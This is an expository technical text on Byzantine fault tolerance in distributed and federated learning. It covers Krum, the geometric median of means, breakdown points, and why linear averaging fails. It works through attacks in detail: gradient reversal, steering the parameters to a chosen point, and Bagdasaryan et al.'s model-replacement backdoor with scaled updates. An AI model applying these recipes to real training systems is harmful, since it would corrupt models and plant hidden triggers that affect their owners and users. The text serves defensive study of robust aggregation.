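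The claim to be first is reasonable because it is limited to stochastic gradient descent on a vector of any length. Feng and colleagues had a guarantee only for a single merge of finished estimates, and Su and Vaidya had one only for a single parameter.

Chen, Su and Xu followed in May 2017. Lili Su had also worked on the 2015 reports. They were motivated from the start by the risk of attack in federated learning on phones. They argued that a company training in its own cloud can protect the process with system design, special hardware and monitoring, but has no such control over its customers' phones, which an outside attacker can reprogram and take over completely.

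Each phone also holds too little data to produce a useful estimate of a complex model alone, which rules out merging finished estimates just once. Communication with phones is slow, which counts against methods that need very many rounds. In each round, therefore, every phone computes a gradient over all its data. The server divides the gradients it receives into groups, averages each group, and takes the geometric median of the averages. For strongly convex losses, the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the total number of examples.

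### Why not replicate the work

State machine replication was already a standard remedy for faulty machines in distributed computing. Several machines start in the same state and apply the same commands in the same order. The correct machines remain in identical states, so a user can accept the majority's output. Blanchard and colleagues considered two ways to apply this to training and rejected both.

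In one version, the machines agree on a sample of data and every machine computes the gradient on it. Suppose 30 machines normally process 100 examples each, or 3,000 per round. Under replication, all 30 process the same 100, which the system must also send to every machine. The 30 machines together do the useful work of one, which defeats the purpose of distributing the training. *AGGREGATHOR* (2019) repeats the point and adds that such a system would be worse than not distributing the work at all, because the machines must also synchronise and communicate.

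In the other version, each machine works on its own data, and the group agrees on which update to apply. An agreement protocol can ensure that all correct machines adopt the same update, but a Byzantine machine may have proposed it. The others cannot tell whether it came from a correct calculation on real data unless they repeat the calculation. A majority vote does not help either, because honest workers with different batches send different vectors, as the five in the earlier example did, and no two may match. SIFT's processors could vote because they ran the same task, so correct results matched.

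A trusted server could also take a middle course, giving each batch to only $2f+1$ workers and accepting the vector that at least $f+1$ of them return, as long as honest machines reproduce the arithmetic exactly. With $f = 1$, the 30 workers would deliver ten verified gradients per round. With $f = 7$, they would deliver two. Replication is therefore possible, but it spends computation on repeated work, which is a weak objection for one suspected fault and a very strong one for many. Blanchard and colleagues wanted a method in which every worker still computes something new.

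### What a trusted server changes

Both 2017 papers keep the usual arrangement of one server and $n$ workers and assume that only workers can be faulty. This removes most of the difficulty that Lamport and his colleagues faced. A worker sends one vector to one recipient, so it cannot send conflicting messages to different recipients. The server alone computes the update and sends the same new parameters to all honest workers, so Condition A, that the loyal generals decide on the same plan, holds trivially. The impossibility proof for three generals no longer applies, because it depends on a loyal lieutenant who cannot tell which of the other two is lying about a message.

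Condition B, which rules out a bad plan, remains. Lamport and colleagues could leave "bad plan" undefined and rely on a majority vote, but a worker in gradient descent can send any vector in $d$ dimensions, so carrying the condition over required a definition of an acceptable result.

Blanchard and colleagues did so for a single round. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $F$ the output of the aggregation rule. The rule is $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilient, for some angle $\alpha$ below 90 degrees, if two conditions hold whatever the $f$ Byzantine workers send. One concerns direction:

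$$\langle \mathbb{E}F,\, g\rangle \;\geq\; (1-\sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 \;>\; 0.$$

The inner product on the left measures how far the output, on average, points along the true gradient. To a first approximation, a step of $-\gamma F$ lowers the loss by $\gamma\langle F, g\rangle$, so a positive inner product means that small steps reduce the loss on average. The condition holds whenever $\mathbb{E}F$ is within a distance $r = \|g\|\sin\alpha$ of $g$. For example, $g = (1, 1.5)$ has length about 1.8. If $\mathbb{E}F$ is within 0.9 of $g$, the condition holds with $\sin\alpha = 0.5$, and the inner product is at least half of what the true gradient would give.

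The other condition is that the second, third and fourth moments of $F$ (the averages of $\|F\|^2$, $\|F\|^3$ and $\|F\|^4$) must stay within bounds set by the moments of an honest gradient. Without this condition, a rule's output could point the right way on average and still occasionally produce an enormous step.

Chen and colleagues judge the result at the end of training instead. They assume a single best parameter vector and bound its distance from the server's final estimate. With $N$ examples in total, the distance is of order $\sqrt{d/N}$ if no worker is faulty. With $f \geq 1$ Byzantine workers, their method keeps it to order $\sqrt{df/N}$, so four faulty workers roughly double the bound.

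Neither definition requires the output to lie in the convex hull of the honest vectors, as multidimensional approximate agreement did. That requirement made the number of machines needed grow with the number of parameters. Krum needs only $n > 2f+2$ for a model of any size, and its output may be a Byzantine worker's vector if that vector is close enough to the honest ones. Krum's proof still depends on the dimension, because it assumes that the noise in an honest gradient, which Blanchard and colleagues write as $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, is small compared with the gradient. Near a minimum the gradient shrinks but the noise does not, so the proof does not guarantee progress beyond a region where the loss is almost flat.

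### The two models compared

The models differ in what an adversary can do over a whole training run, though they look similar at first. The table uses $n$ and $f$ in place of Chen and colleagues' symbols.

| Assumption | Blanchard and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Server | One, reliable | One; only workers can be faulty |
| Timing | Synchronous rounds | Synchronous rounds |
| Silent worker | Counts as the zero vector | Must be Byzantine; the server fills in an arbitrary value |
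| Honest data | Fresh, independent samples from one distribution in every round | Independent samples from one distribution, split evenly and reused in every round |
| Loss | May be non-convex | Strongly convex on average over the distribution |
| Can the faulty set change? | Not discussed; the proof needs at most $f$ bad vectors per round | Yes, from round to round |
| Is $f$ known? | Yes, Krum uses it | Yes, the server knows it |
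| Can a fault corrupt local data? | No separate treatment; the worker's vector is arbitrary in any case | No, but the method still works if at most $f$ different machines have corrupted data |

Synchrony lets the server treat a missing vector as a fault after the deadline and carry on. Both papers leave asynchronous systems to later work. An honest worker that misses the deadline because of a poor connection also counts towards $f$. This hardly matters in a data centre, but it does for phones, which often go offline, and Chen and colleagues list intermittent availability among the problems they had not addressed. Counting a silent worker's vector as zero does little harm by itself. If the fifth worker in the earlier example had sent nothing, the plain average would have been (0.8, 1.2) instead of (1, 1.5), which is a shorter step in the same direction.

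The most important assumption is that all honest data come from one distribution, which allows the 2017 papers to avoid the impossibility result of 2015. When every honest worker estimates the same gradient, honest vectors cluster around it, and the server can distrust a vector far from the rest. If it drops an honest vector by mistake, it loses some precision but no information that the other workers lack. Identical distributions thus serve the same purpose as redundancy in Su and Vaidya's report of July 2015. With heterogeneous data, the problem shown by the example of the four cost functions recurs, and the server cannot tell an unusual honest worker from a Byzantine one. The assumption is hard to defend in federated learning, where each phone holds one person's data. Blanchard and colleagues in effect classify the unusual worker as faulty, since they list biased data among the causes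 of Byzantine failure.

Reusing the data makes the proof harder. A Byzantine vector in round 1 changes the parameters at which every honest worker computes its gradient in round 2. If the samples are fixed, an adversary that knows the data could steer the parameters towards a point where the honest gradients are poor estimates. Fresh samples would avoid this problem because their sampling errors are independent of earlier rounds. Chen and colleagues therefore prove that their combined gradient is close to the true one at all relevant parameter values simultaneously.

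Their ban on corrupting local data matters because the set of faulty machines can change every round. Over a long run, the attacker may control every machine at some point. If it could corrupt the data on each one, eventually no honest data might remain. Under the ban, a machine's data stay intact, so it sends correct gradients again once the attacker leaves.

If $f$ is known, the server can determine how much protection it needs. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating $f$ from past failure statistics. This is sensible for accidental faults, but an attacker has no reason to match the historical rate. If the true number exceeds the assumed one, neither guarantee applies.

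### When the server itself may be faulty

The assumption of a trusted server helps the most, and every defense depends on it. A faulty server can ignore the workers and write any parameters into the model, and no aggregation rule can prevent this because the server runs the rule. In federated learning, trusting the server is natural, since the company that runs it wants the model to work, while the phones belong to strangers. This reason does not apply to accidental faults, where the server may well be the same kind of computer as the workers. The remaining argument is that with a thousand workers and one server of equal quality, nearly all faults will occur in workers.

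In a footnote in both the March and July papers, Blanchard and colleagues suggest protecting the server by state machine replication, the remedy they had rejected for the workers. Two of them, El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui, later argued against replicating the server too. In *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (2019), they and their colleagues point out that replicated servers would have to agree on the exact order of all model updates, and would keep exchanging vectors of up to several hundred megabytes in systems where the network is already the bottleneck. Chen and colleagues mention that their algorithm also works with several servers, but they mean servers that share the communication load and do not discuss faulty ones.

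With several servers that may be faulty, workers send their gradients to every server, so a Byzantine worker can again send different gradients to different servers. A Byzantine server can also send different parameters to different workers. Condition A therefore no longer holds automatically. El-Mhamdi and colleagues avoid exact agreement because, they argue, training only needs copies of the model that stay close and end up accurate, not identical ones. In their algorithm, ByzSGD, each server combines the gradients it receives and updates its own copy. The copies drift apart for a fixed number of steps. Then the servers exchange them and each takes the coordinate-wise median, which brings the copies closer together again. A worker likewise takes the coordinate-wise median of the models it receives before it computes a gradient. This method resembles the approximate agreement of the 1980s.

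The method works without any limit on message delays, but it needs at least $3f+1$ workers to tolerate $f$ faulty workers and at least $3s+2$ servers to tolerate $s$ faulty servers, so tolerating one faulty server takes at least five servers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured about 32% overhead in convergence compared with ordinary TensorFlow, and a throughput overhead of 24% to 220%, depending on the setting.

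## Why one worker controls a linear average

A linear rule multiplies each worker's vector by a fixed non-zero weight and adds up the results. Blanchard and colleagues showed that no such rule tolerates even one Byzantine worker. Their Lemma 1 covers every rule of the form

$$F(V_1,\dots,V_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i V_i, \qquad \lambda_i \neq 0 .$$

In every round, a single Byzantine worker can make $F$ equal any vector $U$ with $d$ entries, so it can prevent training from converging.

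To prove this, call the faulty worker number $n$. The other workers contribute $\sum_{i<n}\lambda_i V_i$ to the sum, and the faulty worker has to supply the difference between that and $U$. The server will multiply its vector by $\lambda_n$, so it divides the difference by $\lambda_n$ beforehand and sends

$$V_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\,U-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}\,V_i .$$

When the server computes the weighted sum, the honest terms cancel, leaving only $U$. The proof makes no assumptions about the loss, the data or the number of parameters. It also applies to all-reduce, where the machines compute the same sum without a server.

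For a plain average every weight is $1/n$, and the formula becomes $V_n = nU-\sum_{i<n}V_i$.

### Reversing the gradient

Take the first four workers of the earlier example, who sent (1, 2), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 2), and suppose the fifth is now Byzantine. The honest vectors add up to (4, 6), so their mean is (1, 1.5). The faulty worker wants the server to step in exactly the opposite direction, so it chooses $U = (-1, -1.5)$ and sends

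$$V_5 = 5\cdot(-1,-1.5)-(4,6)=(-9,-13.5).$$

The five vectors add up to (−5, −7.5), and their average is (−1, −1.5). The server subtracts the learning rate times this average, which moves the parameters along the honest mean instead of against it. If the honest mean is close to the true gradient, a small step in this direction raises the loss. If the worker repeats the attack in every round, the system performs gradient ascent.

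The vector (−9, −13.5) is −9 times the honest mean. In general, to reverse the honest mean, one of $n$ workers must send $-(2n-1)$ times that mean, which is −1,999 times with a thousand workers. Adding honest workers therefore makes the necessary vector longer but doesn't protect the average.

The fifth vector is about 16 units long and none of the others is longer than 2.3, so anyone who looked at the five would suspect it. But an averaging server gives every vector the same weight, whatever its length.

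### Choosing the parameters

Control of the average gives the worker control of the model itself. The server computes $x_{t+1}=x_t-\gamma F$. If the worker wants the parameters to be at some point $x^*$ after the round, it solves this equation for $F$ and gets

$$U=\frac{x_t-x^*}{\gamma}, \qquad V_n=\frac{n\,(x_t-x^*)}{\gamma}-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}V_i .$$

For example, let the current parameters be $x_t=(3,3)$, the learning rate 0.1, and the worker's target $x^*=(10,-4)$. The average has to be $U=(-7,7)/0.1=(-70,70)$. The same four honest vectors sum to $(4,6)$, so the worker sends $5\cdot(-70,70)-(4,6)=(-354,344)$. The server averages the five vectors, gets $(-70,70)$, and computes $(3,3)-0.1\cdot(-70,70)=(10,-4)$.

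A smaller learning rate $\gamma$ does not help, because the worker divides by $\gamma$ and sends a longer vector. The table lists what the worker would send for several goals, given the same honest vectors.

| Goal | Average required, $U$ | Vector sent, $V_5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the parameters where they are | (0, 0) | (−4, −6) |
| Reverse the honest mean | (−1, −1.5) | (−9, −13.5) |
| Take a step ten times too long | (10, 15) | (46, 69) |
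| Move the parameters from (3, 3) to (10, −4) | (−70, 70) | (−354, 344) |

Of the four vectors, the one that stops the training is the shortest. Under the third goal, the average points in the right direction but still does damage, because the step is too long and overshoots the minimum.

How long the damage lasts depends on the loss and on whether the worker keeps attacking. Suppose the worker moves the parameters to $x^*$ in one round and sends correct gradients afterwards. Training then resumes from $x^*$. For strongly convex losses, Chen and colleagues quote a standard bound under which gradient descent without faults approaches the best parameters exponentially fast from any starting point. In the most favourable case of that bound, the distance to the best parameters shrinks by at least 13% per round, so about 48 rounds are enough to undo a thousandfold increase in that distance. One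 bad round therefore delays training, unless it is the last round, in which case the worker has chosen the final model. A deep network's loss is not convex, and training is not guaranteed to recover a model as good as the one before the attack.

### What the proof needs

The lemma rests on a few premises, and the damage does not disappear equally with each of them.

To set the average to any chosen $U$, the faulty worker must be able to send a vector of any length. Ordinary number formats hardly limit the length, since a 32-bit floating-point number can be as large as about $3\times10^{38}$. If the server discarded every vector longer than some bound $B$, the worker could contribute at most $\lambda_n B$ to the sum and could not produce most choices of $U$.

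The attack works only if the Byzantine worker's weight is nonzero. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the server could cancel the attack by setting $\lambda_n$ to 0, but it would first have to find out which worker is Byzantine. A small weight doesn't prevent the attack, because the worker can send a larger vector. If the five workers have weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, the honest part of the sum is (1, 1.4), and the fifth worker needs to send $(-2,-2.9)/0.05=(-40,-58)$ to produce the same output of (−1, −1.5) as before. In federated averaging, a phone that holds a millionth of the training examples has a millionth of the weight, and it can compensate by multiplying its vector by a million.

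The argument also requires the weights to be fixed before the server looks at the vectors. Choosing them by arrival time or at random does not by itself protect the average. A server with backup workers ignores whoever is late, so a faulty worker only has to reply on time. Chen and colleagues reject averaging a random subset of the vectors because their adversary also knows the server's random choices, but the method does little good even if those choices are secret. If the server draws two of five workers at random in each round, the faulty one is in the average 40% of the time, and the chance that it is left out of ten consecutive rounds is about 0.6%. The expected value of the random average also equals the full average, so the vector (−9, −13.5) still reverses the expected step.

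If the weights depend on what the vectors contain, the rule is no longer linear. The proof then no longer applies, because the worker can't divide by $\lambda_n$ when a change in $V_n$ may also change $\lambda_n$. Any defence against arbitrary vectors must therefore be non-linear, though many non-linear rules are useless as defences. For example, a server might compute the ordinary average and then shorten it to length 1. This limits the size of the step, but the faulty worker still chooses its direction.

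The formula for $V_n$ contains the other workers' vectors, but the worker needs them only to make the output exactly $U$. If it guesses the honest sum instead, the output misses $U$ by no more than the error in that guess. A worker that only wants to ruin the average can send an enormous vector in any direction without knowing anything about the others.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians had described the same weakness of the mean decades earlier. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, trace the breakdown point to Frank Hampel's doctoral thesis of 1968 and an article he published in 1971. The version for a finite number of observations comes from David Donoho in 1982 and from Donoho and Peter Huber in 1983. For an estimate $T$ computed from $n$ observations, it is

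$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{1}{n}\,\min\Big\{k:\ \text{altering } k \text{ observations can move } T \text{ arbitrarily far}\Big\}.$$

Corrupting one of $n$ values ($k=1$) is enough to move their mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is $1/n$. The median's breakdown point is about one half.

The mean's breakdown point is given as either $1/n$ or zero, and Feng, Xu and Mannor gave it as zero. One reason for the zero figure is that $1/n$ tends to zero as the number of observations grows. Another is that statisticians define the breakdown point in two ways. Some use the smallest fraction of bad observations that can push the estimate arbitrarily far. Others use the largest fraction that cannot, as in *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT. Both definitions describe the same behaviour, and their values differ by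 one observation. With five observations, the mean's breakdown point is 1/5 under the first definition and 0 under the second, while the median's is 3/5 and 2/5.

Davies and Gather defend the limit in the definition by comparing it to differentiation, where a limit also describes what happens for small but finite changes. The comparison works well for the mean, which responds to errors of any size, not only to very large ones. If one of five workers shifts its vector by 10 units, the mean moves by 2, and if the worker shifts it by 1,000, the mean moves by 200.

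Lemma 1 is stronger than the statement that one bad input can break down the mean. Breakdown requires only that the faulty input can push the estimate arbitrarily far, while under the lemma the faulty worker can place the estimate at any point it chooses. According to *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators*, the minimum of a set of numbers breaks down as easily as the mean, because one very negative number can lower it without limit. The first entries of the four honest vectors are 1, 1, 2 and 0, so their minimum is 0. A fifth worker can lower that minimum to −1,000,000 but cannot raise it to 0.5.

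A high breakdown point does not guarantee a good rule. A rule that always outputs zero has the best possible breakdown point because no input can change its output, but it never trains anything. Davies and Gather argue that comparing breakdown points seems useful only among estimates that shift with the data, meaning that adding the same vector to every observation also adds it to the estimate. Among these estimates, the highest breakdown point is about one half.

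### Squared distances

The mean gives in so easily because it is the point $z$ that minimises the total of the squared distances, $\sum_i\|z-V_i\|^2$. Setting the derivative of this total to zero gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(V_i-z)=0 .$$

Each term acts like a force that pulls $z$ towards $V_i$, with strength proportional to the distance between them. The pull therefore grows without limit as $V_i$ moves farther from $z$.

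In the reversed-gradient example, the point of balance is (−1, −1.5). The four honest vectors pull it by (8, 12), and the faulty vector pulls it by (−8, −12). The squared distances from this point total 263, compared with 328 from the honest mean, (1, 1.5), where the faulty vector accounts for 325. Moving from the honest mean to the point of balance increases the distance to all four honest vectors, but the total still falls because the faulty vector's squared distance makes up most of it.

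The geometric median minimises the sum of unsquared distances to the vectors, so each vector pulls on it with a force of 1, however far away it is. A single faulty vector therefore cannot outweigh four honest ones that roughly agree. For the same five vectors, the geometric median is (1, 1), the vector that worker 2 sent, and it stays there if the faulty worker sends (−9000, −13500) instead.

*Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) gives a general result for observations that are single numbers. Many estimates are the value of $z$ that minimises a sum of the form $\sum_i\rho(x_i-z)$, where $\rho$ is a symmetric function. The derivative of $\rho$ determines how strongly each observation pulls the estimate. If this derivative never decreases and stays within fixed limits, the breakdown point is one half. For the mean, $\rho$ is the square, and its derivative grows without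 limit.

### Which conditions averaging violates

Blanchard and colleagues formalize these observations as $(\alpha,f)$-Byzantine resilience, which sets two conditions on an aggregation rule for gradient descent. Whatever the $f$ Byzantine workers send, the output $F$ must on average point along the true gradient $g$, so that $\langle\mathbb{E}F,g\rangle$ is positive, and its moments must stay within limits. The Byzantine workers may occupy any positions in the list, and their vectors may depend on the honest ones. Averaging satisfies both conditions when $f=0$, but a single Byzantine worker can violate either one, using a different attack for each.

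For the condition on direction, write $B$ for the faulty worker's vector. The honest vectors each have expectation $g$, so

$$\langle\mathbb{E}F,g\rangle=\frac{(n-1)\|g\|^2+\langle\mathbb{E}B,g\rangle}{n}.$$

This is zero or negative when $B$, on average, points against the gradient with at least $n-1$ times the gradient's length. With five workers, a vector of $-4g$ stops progress on average, and the attack that reverses the honest mean gives exactly $-\|g\|^2$. A worker that only flips the sign of its gradient does much less harm. It sends $-g$ on average, so the expected output is $0.6\,g$ and training continues more slowly. Averaging still fails the definition, which must hold for every possible $B$.

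The condition on moments can fail even when the direction is perfect. Suppose the faulty worker tosses a coin and sends either $g+Me$ or $g-Me$, where $e$ is some direction of length 1 and $M$ is a huge number. Its vector equals $g$ on average, so the average output is also exactly $g$. But if each honest vector has variance $\sigma^2$, the second moment of the output is

$$\mathbb{E}\|F\|^2=\|g\|^2+\frac{(n-1)\sigma^2}{n^2}+\frac{M^2}{n^2},$$

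and the last term has no upper limit. Each step throws the parameters a long way in one direction or the other, and it is no comfort that the throws cancel on average.

Researchers have since largely replaced this definition with a simpler one, as Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, explain. A rule is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every group $S$ of $n-f$ workers that might be the honest ones,

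$$\|F-\bar V_S\|^2\;\leq\;\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|V_i-\bar V_S\|^2 ,$$

where $\bar V_S$ is the mean of the group's vectors. In words, the output may miss the honest mean by an amount that depends on how much the honest vectors disagree. The definition involves no probabilities and doesn't require the honest vectors to come from one distribution, so it suits heterogeneous data better.

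Averaging fails this criterion for every finite $\kappa$. In the running example, the mean squared distance of the honest vectors from their own mean is 0.75. The reversed average misses the honest mean by a squared distance of 13, so $\kappa$ would have to be at least 17. The attack that sends the parameters to (10, −4) would require a $\kappa$ of about 13,000, and a more distant target would require a larger one. For five workers and one fault, Bareilles and colleagues prove a bound of about 7.8 for Krum. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) gives a corresponding value of about 7.1 for the geometric median. No rule can achieve a $\kappa$ below 1/3 with five workers and one fault.

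### Model replacement

The attacks so far spoil the training, which the model's owner would soon notice. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) uses the same algebra for an attack that is harder to notice. The attacker wants to insert a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen wrong answer on certain inputs and work normally on everything else. For example, an image classifier might label green cars as birds.

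In their version of federated averaging there are $K$ phones, and the server selects $m$ of them in each round. Each selected phone trains the current model $x_t$ on its own data, gets a new model $L_i$, and sends back the difference. The server then computes

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(L_i-x_t),$$

where $\eta$ is a second learning rate that the server applies to the combined update. This is a linear rule in which every difference has the weight $\eta/K$. If phone $m$ belongs to the attacker, who wants the new model to be $X$, the lemma gives the model that the phone has to submit:

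$$L_m=x_t+\frac{K}{\eta}(X-x_t)-\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}(L_i-x_t)\;\approx\; x_t+\frac{K}{\eta}(X-x_t).$$

The approximation drops the other phones' changes, which point in different directions and roughly cancel once the model is close to convergence. The attacker therefore does not need to know them. It starts from $x_t$, trains a model with a backdoor, multiplies the difference between that model and $x_t$ by $K/\eta$, and submits the result. An attacker who does not know $K$ or $\eta$ can raise the factor each round and check how well the backdoor works in the model that comes back.

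Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on image classification with 100 participants, ten per round, and on next-word prediction for posts by about 83,000 Reddit users, 100 per round. They used a scaling factor of 100 in both tasks. After a single attacker took part in one round, the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time, and accuracy on the ordinary task did not suffer. The effect faded gradually as the honest participants kept training, but even one of the weaker backdoors remained effective for more than 20 rounds.

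In the single-round test, an attacker who only poisoned the training data and then followed the protocol failed to plant the backdoor. Averaging dilutes a harmful contribution when the participant submits what the training program produced, but an attacker who controls the message can undo the dilution with one multiplication.

This kind of target also partly explains why the attack's effect lasts. If a worker moves the parameters to an arbitrary point such as (10, −4), the honest gradients there are likely to be large and to push the model away. A model with a backdoor already does well at the ordinary task, so honest participants' gradients tend to change it little, especially if their data contain nothing like the trigger. In the image experiments, the researchers arranged the data so that only the attacker held pictures with the chosen feature. They note that the model loses the backdoor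 faster when other participants have similar pictures.

All of this took place in a simulation on one computer, and later papers describe limits to the attack. In the experiments of *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020), the honest participants' changes did not cancel as the approximation assumes, and the researchers replaced the full scaling factor with an adjustable one that could be smaller. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement potentially very effective but less realistic in practice than a backdoor that builds up over many rounds. For instance, a participant cannot choose the round in which the server selects it. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that federated models often keep training after they have converged, so an attacker can wait. They also found that a factor below $K/\eta$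 still produces a working backdoor, although it does not replace the model completely.

Many federated systems protect participants' privacy with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the submissions. The server therefore cannot inspect individual vectors to check whether one has been scaled up a hundredfold.

### Non-linear rules

Under the rules that researchers proposed in response, how much each vector counts depends on the vectors' contents. These rules include Krum, the geometric median of means, which Chen and colleagues compute over groups of workers, and the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each entry separately. If the fifth worker in the example sends (−9, −13.5), Krum outputs (1, 2), and both the geometric median, with each worker as its own group, and the coordinate-wise median output (1, 1). All three outputs are vectors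 that honest workers sent. These rules have drawbacks in federated learning, where Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that Krum made their backdoor attack more effective. They also object that medians are incompatible with secure aggregation and greatly reduce the accuracy of complex models when participants' data differ.

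## What the omniscient adversary knows

The faulty worker in Lemma 1 calculates its vector from the other workers' vectors, so it needs to know what they sent. Both 2017 papers assume an omniscient adversary, one that knows the aggregation rule and every honest worker's vector before it chooses its own. The proofs also depend on limits to what this adversary can do.

### What the 2017 papers grant and withhold

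Blanchard and colleagues assume that the Byzantine workers have full knowledge of the system. Chen and colleagues list in more detail what these workers know.

| | Blanchard and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule | Adversary knows it | Adversary knows it, and all the other programs |
| Honest vectors of the round | Adversary knows them | Adversary knows them |
| Training data | Not mentioned | Adversary knows all $N$ examples |
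| Server's random choices | None, since the rule is deterministic | Adversary knows them |
| Honest workers' messages | Adversary cannot alter them | Adversary cannot alter them |
| Server | Adversary cannot corrupt it | Adversary cannot corrupt it |
| Honest workers' data | Adversary cannot alter them | Adversary cannot alter them |

Knowing the data gives the adversary a large advantage in Chen and colleagues' protocol, because each honest worker computes its gradient over its entire share of the data rather than a random batch. The adversary can therefore work out what every honest worker would send for any parameters, and could simulate the whole training run before sending its first vector. Blanchard and colleagues' honest workers instead draw fresh samples each round. Their definition of resilience lets the Byzantine vectors depend on the honest vectors of the same round, but does not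 specify whether they can depend on samples not yet drawn.

The omniscient adversary cannot alter honest workers' messages. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, drop this restriction and consider attackers on the wires or network interfaces who can change individual numbers in any worker's vector. With five workers, changing one number in each vector would leave the server with no intact vector. Xie and colleagues prove that any rule that outputs one of the vectors it received, as Krum does, fails in this model. The coordinate-wise median can still work if fewer than half of the values for each parameter are corrupted.

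### Why the proofs assume so much

An attacker's strategy is a function that turns what the attacker knows into the vectors it sends. If a theorem holds for every function of all the honest vectors, it also holds for an attacker who sees only two of them, because that attacker's strategies are functions that don't depend on the rest. For the same reason, the theorem covers accidents such as a memory fault that fills a vector with random numbers, which is equivalent to a strategy that uses none of the honest vectors. Blanchard and colleagues' definition even covers vectors built from the true gradient $g$, which no machine in the system has access to.

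Similarly, *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (2026) analyses only the case with the largest permitted number of faulty devices, since its bound also holds when there are fewer. It assumes nothing about the faulty messages except that they have finite length.

The proof of Krum's guarantee needs no assumption about the attacker's knowledge. The difficult case is a round in which Krum selects a Byzantine vector $B$. Krum selects the vector with the lowest score, which is the total squared distance to its $n-f-2$ nearest vectors, so $B$'s score is no higher than that of any honest vector $V_i$. Some of $V_i$'s nearest vectors may be Byzantine. But $f+1$ other vectors are not among its nearest, and at most $f$ of those are Byzantine, so at least one honest vector is at least as far from $V_i$ as all of its nearest vectors. Distances between honest vectors therefore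 limit $V_i$'s score, which limits how far $B$ can be from the honest vectors. None of these steps depends on how the attacker chose $B$.

A narrower fault model allows more exact results. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) assumes that each Byzantine client adds Gaussian noise to its update with a fixed probability. Under this assumption, sending only $M$ of the model's $D$ parameters multiplies the expected energy of the noise by $M/D$. The calculation does not cover a client that chooses its error deliberately.

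Krum's theorem is more impressive because it holds against an adversary who knows everything. An impossibility result is weaker when it needs such an adversary, so Lemma 1 would be less worrying if averaging failed only against one.

### Random subsets and later rounds

An adversary that knows the server's random choices can defeat the simple repair of averaging a randomly drawn subset of the vectors. Suppose workers 1 to 4 are honest and send (1, 2), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 2), whose mean is (1, 1.5), while the adversary controls worker 5 and wants the output to be (−1, −1.5). If the server draws workers 2 and 5, the adversary can send $2\cdot(-1,-1.5)-(1,1)=(-3,-4)$ and get exactly that output. Chen and colleagues also let the adversary control different machines in different rounds, so if it learns the draw early enough, it can take over a machine that the server is about to use.

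If the draw is secret, the worker can substitute the honest mean for its unknown partner's vector and send (−3, −4.5). If the partner is worker 3, the output is (−0.5, −1.75), which still points against the honest mean. Under a secret draw, the attacker controls the output less precisely and has no influence in rounds when the server leaves it out.

In Chen and colleagues' method, the server fixes $k$ groups of workers in advance, without randomness, and takes the geometric median of the group averages. An adversary that knows the groups can spoil $f$ of them by corrupting $f$ workers, one in each, so $k$ must be more than $2f$.

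The adversary can also use its knowledge of the data to steer the parameters towards points where the honest gradients are poor. Suppose that any parameter vector fixed in advance has a 1% chance of getting a badly wrong gradient from the sampled data. Among a thousand candidate vectors, about ten would be bad, and the adversary can find them even if ordinary training would never come near one. A guarantee that holds for each point separately is therefore not enough.

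Chen and colleagues' guarantee is therefore uniform, covering all points at once. Let $Z_\ell(x)$ be the error in group $\ell$'s average gradient at parameters $x$ when all its workers are honest, and let $x^*$ be the best parameters. They show that, with high probability, at least $(1-\beta)k+f$ of the groups satisfy

$$C_\beta\,\|Z_\ell(x)\|\;\leq\;\xi_2\|x-x^*\|+\xi_1\qquad\text{for every } x .$$

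Here $\beta$ is a fraction below one half, $C_\beta = 2(1-\beta)/(1-2\beta)$, and $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are small when each group has enough data. In any round the adversary can spoil at most $f$ of these groups, which leaves $(1-\beta)k$ accurate ones, more than half. The geometric median of the group averages then misses the true gradient by no more than the right-hand side. It follows that

$$\|x_t-x^*\|\;\leq\;(1-\rho)\,\|x_{t-1}-x^*\|+\gamma\,\xi_1 ,$$

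where $\rho$ is positive if $\xi_2$ is small enough. The distance to $x^*$ shrinks by a fixed proportion each round until it reaches a floor of about $\gamma\xi_1/\rho$.

The only randomness in this argument is in the draw of the data, before training starts. If the draw is good, the bound holds whatever the adversary does in any round. Each group needs on the order of $d\log(N/k)$ examples, where $d$ is the number of parameters, so a large model requires a lot of data.

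### How much knowledge it takes to break an average

Lemma 1 gives the faulty worker exact control because it knows the honest sum $S=\sum_{i<n}V_i$. Suppose it has only an estimate $\hat S$. It sends $nU-\hat S$, and the server computes

$$\frac{S+nU-\hat S}{n}=U+\frac{S-\hat S}{n}.$$

The output differs from the target $U$ by the error in the estimate divided by $n$. Each honest vector is again $V_i=g+e_i$, where the errors $e_i$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$.

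If the attacker knows the true gradient but none of the honest vectors, its best guess is $\hat S=(n-1)g$. The difference $S-\hat S$ is the sum of $n-1$ independent errors, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{S-\hat S}{n}\right\|^2=\frac{(n-1)\sigma^2}{n^2}.$$

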